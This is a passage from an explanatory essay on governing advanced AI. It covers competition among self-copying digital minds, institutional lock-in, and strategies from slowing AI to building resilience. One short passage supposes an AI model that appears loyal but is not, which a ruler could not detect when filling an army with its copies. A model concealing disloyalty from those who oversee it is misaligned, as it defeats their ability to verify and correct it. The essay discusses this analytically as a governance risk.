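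Assadi imagines something similar happening to digital minds that can copy themselves. In uncontrolled competition, versions that worked harder or feared failure more would spread at the expense of the rest. Over many rounds of copying, the world's main decision-makers could come to want things that hardly anyone wanted at the start.

Competition seems weaker than this today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and Assadi thinks looser rules could make these countries more competitive. He suggests that technology has recently changed too fast for competition to eliminate practices that put a country at a disadvantage, but that competition will have time to do so if technical progress eventually stops. If he is right, rapid change partly protects countries from competitive pressure, even though it makes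 deliberate choices harder.

### Assadi's three ways out

A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give an advantage to those who adopt them. It might form by agreement, or by conquest if one country's economy suddenly outgrew all the others. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent. A country that started at 15 per cent and had a similar growth spurt might end up with nearly all of the world economy.

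Strong coordination between separate states could have the same effect. Assadi's examples of coordination are the fishers of Alanya and the international agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The remaining possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that a group can safely ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them by sea.

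Assadi expects technology to make bargaining at least somewhat easier, partly because new tools could remove some of the obstacles Fearon identified. If people become much richer, they may also have less reason to fight over money.

But technology can also help cheats. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting warheads under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The code had to look fair while secretly helping one side. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could take credit for dismantling fakes. Assadi therefore thinks nobody should be very confident that future technology will favour openness over deception.

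### Putting numbers on it

Assadi turns his argument into a calculation. If competition will shape the future unless at least one of the three ways out appears, then the chance of an evolutionary future is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no figures, so the probabilities in this table are only illustrations.

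| | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pessimist** | 90% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| **Even odds throughout** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| **Optimist** | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% |
| **Nearly sure of world government** | 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.3% |

Even the optimist, who gives each way out a 70 per cent chance, is left with a 2.7 per cent risk. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might fail to control competition. These figures apply only if humanity survives and keeps control of AI. A 20 per cent chance of failing to do both would reduce the 12.5 per cent figure to 10 per cent.

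The weak point is the assumption that nothing else would work. Perhaps a few large countries could ban the worst practices without coordinating on much else. If such partial measures had a 30 per cent chance of being enough, the 12.5 per cent would drop to about 9 per cent. The calculation is much more useful for showing how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger than as a forecast.

### Institutions that last too long

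A world government would bring its own danger. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a worldwide totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no better way of life in another country. *Lock-in* describes institutions or values so entrenched that later generations have little chance of changing them.

Institutions can last a long time without AI. In 1787 John Adams predicted that America's "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". But institutions can change when rulers die, successors disagree with them, or supporters change their minds. A 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work, could remove these causes of change. Assadi draws on this paper, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse.

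Software could preserve what its makers wanted in far more detail than a written constitution, which leaves much open to interpretation. Error correction would keep copies of that record accurate. An AI need not age, and if its goals drifted, somebody could restore an earlier version. A ruler could then staff the army and the civil service with copies of one loyal model and replace any that changed.

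Small differences in a regime's annual risk of falling greatly change its chance of lasting a century. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting that long. If AI reduced the annual risk to 0.01 per cent, its chance would be 99 per cent.

Lock-in can happen without a dictator. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could have machines enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. If the colonial powers had been able to do this in 1925, they might have guaranteed one another's empires forever. Yet governments may need very strong commitments to avoid war. An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad treaty, but in Fearon's example the weaker party needs protection for as long as the other remains stronger.

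Nobody knows whether such control over AI is possible. Assadi points out that if future systems resemble today's, they may be almost as hard to understand or modify as human brains. A ruler who could not verify a model's loyalty might unknowingly fill the army with copies of a disloyal one.

### Slowing AI down

People who take these dangers seriously disagree about what to do, largely because they make different assumptions about how much technical progress helps with governance.

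| Response | What it assumes about technical progress |
|---|---|
| **Slow AI down** | It helps governance too little or too late, so institutions need more time |
| **Build protective tools first** | It can help a great deal if the right tools arrive early enough |
| **Invest in institutions** | It helps only if people redesign institutions to go with it |
| **Rely on resilience and gradual adoption** | Its effects depend on people and organisations, which change slowly enough for society to adapt |

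MacAskill and Moorhouse would use several of these approaches at once. One way to slow the fastest period of change is to require safety tests before a company releases a model. They think this would need international agreement, because otherwise less careful countries would gain an advantage. A group of allies with a large lead could also slow down at the most dangerous moment without being overtaken.

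One counterintuitive proposal is to speed up work on AI algorithms now. Fewer easy improvements would then remain when AI begins to automate AI research, so the burst of progress that follows may be smaller. This would leave less time to prepare now in exchange for a calmer period later that may never come, and many people who want a slowdown would presumably reject that trade.

A slowdown also needs rival governments to cooperate. If they could easily agree to slow AI, they could probably agree on many of its dangers too, and a slowdown would be less attractive. The extra time would help only if legislators used it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei for wanting to begin with transparency laws and add stricter rules as evidence accumulates. He expects powerful AI within a year or two, which leaves very little time for a second round of laws.

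### Building protective tools first

*Differential technology development* means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi applies this idea to tools that check facts, forecast events, negotiate agreements and verify that the parties keep them.

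Useful products often arrive long after they become possible. Qureshi notes that researchers had shown by the mid-2000s that the technology behind the Covid mRNA vaccines worked, but the vaccines arrived only in late 2020. A few people working on a neglected tool might therefore make it available months earlier. If technology were advancing ten times faster than usual, a six-month head start would equal five years of progress at the usual rate.

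This approach has a practical advantage over slowing AI down, because a team can build a forecasting tool without persuading every company and government to agree. But companies may build profitable tools anyway, so Qureshi recommends looking for gaps in the market. Banks will pay for forecasts of share prices, for example, but few customers will pay for help with ethical reasoning. Work on forecasting might also make AI better at dangerous kinds of planning, and a group with better tools than everyone else could use them to take power.

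Qureshi thinks the benefits probably outweigh these risks because most harmful decisions come from mistakes or failed cooperation, and few from malice. That fits a war neither side wanted better than it fits the sugar tariff, where the producers act knowingly. The tools also have to reach the people who make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse complained in 2025 that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models. They wanted governments to change the rules that restrict access and train staff in advance. Qureshi, who is less certain about which projects would help, suggests that a few hundred more people work on these tools for now.

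### Investing in institutions

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most capable models, and within hours the company switched them off for everyone. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White see this as a sign that AI has outpaced the institutions meant to govern it. The episode also shows that a government can act on AI quickly, though in this case it lacked a precise way to do so, or at least did not use one.

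Weyl and colleagues argue that society invests heavily in AI and far too little in preparing for it. They call this preparation "reverse alignment". Whereas AI alignment is meant to make AI fit human values, reverse alignment would change laws, skills and organisations so that people could use AI safely and share its benefits. They propose a set of "sociotechnical grand challenges", large coordinated projects on problems such as proving identity online, retraining workers and preventing AI-written filings from overwhelming courts.

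Weyl and colleagues use the law to explain why better tools alone would not be enough. Investigating someone used to take officials a lot of work, which discouraged them from pursuing weak or vindictive cases. AI removes much of that work, which gives the executive more power. Weyl and colleagues want permanent records of how officials use AI, and legal models that let citizens contest official decisions with similarly little work.

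They support their case with examples of institutions that people built deliberately. In 1944, 44 countries agreed at Bretton Woods to set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. More recently, India created shared digital systems for identity and payments, which brought hundreds of millions of people into banking. But failures of the identity system have denied some poor people food rations and pensions, and the system could also help a government watch its citizens.

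Most of these examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and Bretton Woods followed a depression and two world wars. Weyl and colleagues do mention a failure, the "smart cities" projects of about a decade ago, most of which struggled to deliver. They attribute this to experts from different fields disagreeing about what problem they were solving, much as Rittel and Webber would have predicted. Their remedies include lending technologists to governments and civil servants to laboratories. They also say rebuilding institutions after earlier technological revolutions took decades of investment, which would be far too slow for the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

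In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that scientists should help reform universities, professional societies and democratic organisations before AI disrupts them.

### Resilience and gradual adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave more time to govern it. They distinguished between inventing new AI methods, developing products and people deciding to adopt them, and argued that each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. They warned that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology in this sense.

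Their 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani takes very rapid progress in AI more seriously, including the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes. They criticise both AI executives who treat human and organisational obstacles as irrelevant and people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

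Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may say that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. The researchers think the sceptic has identified the obstacle, but that the next step is to find out whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. They therefore favour serious reform of institutions as well as patience.

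For dangers that reform can't prevent, they want more *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Making AI systems safe is only one part of their plan, since they expect very capable models to remain widely available. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures of this kind against engineered diseases, including ultraviolet lights that disinfect indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and systems for tracking new pathogens. All of these would also help in a natural pandemic.

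Gradual adoption offers less protection against deliberate harm. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal needs only a capable model and a target. If defenders adopt AI as slowly as hospitals do, the obstacles that give society time to adapt will also leave it exposed to attackers who adopt it faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much preparation would cost little even if the acceleration never came. Suppose a stock of protective equipment costs $1 billion and would prevent $500 billion of harm if technology suddenly sped up. The equipment is worth buying if the chance of such a speed-up is above 0.2 per cent. If slowing technology down would prevent the same harm but cost $200 billion in delayed benefits, it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 60 per cent should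 therefore both buy the equipment, but only the second should support the slowdown.
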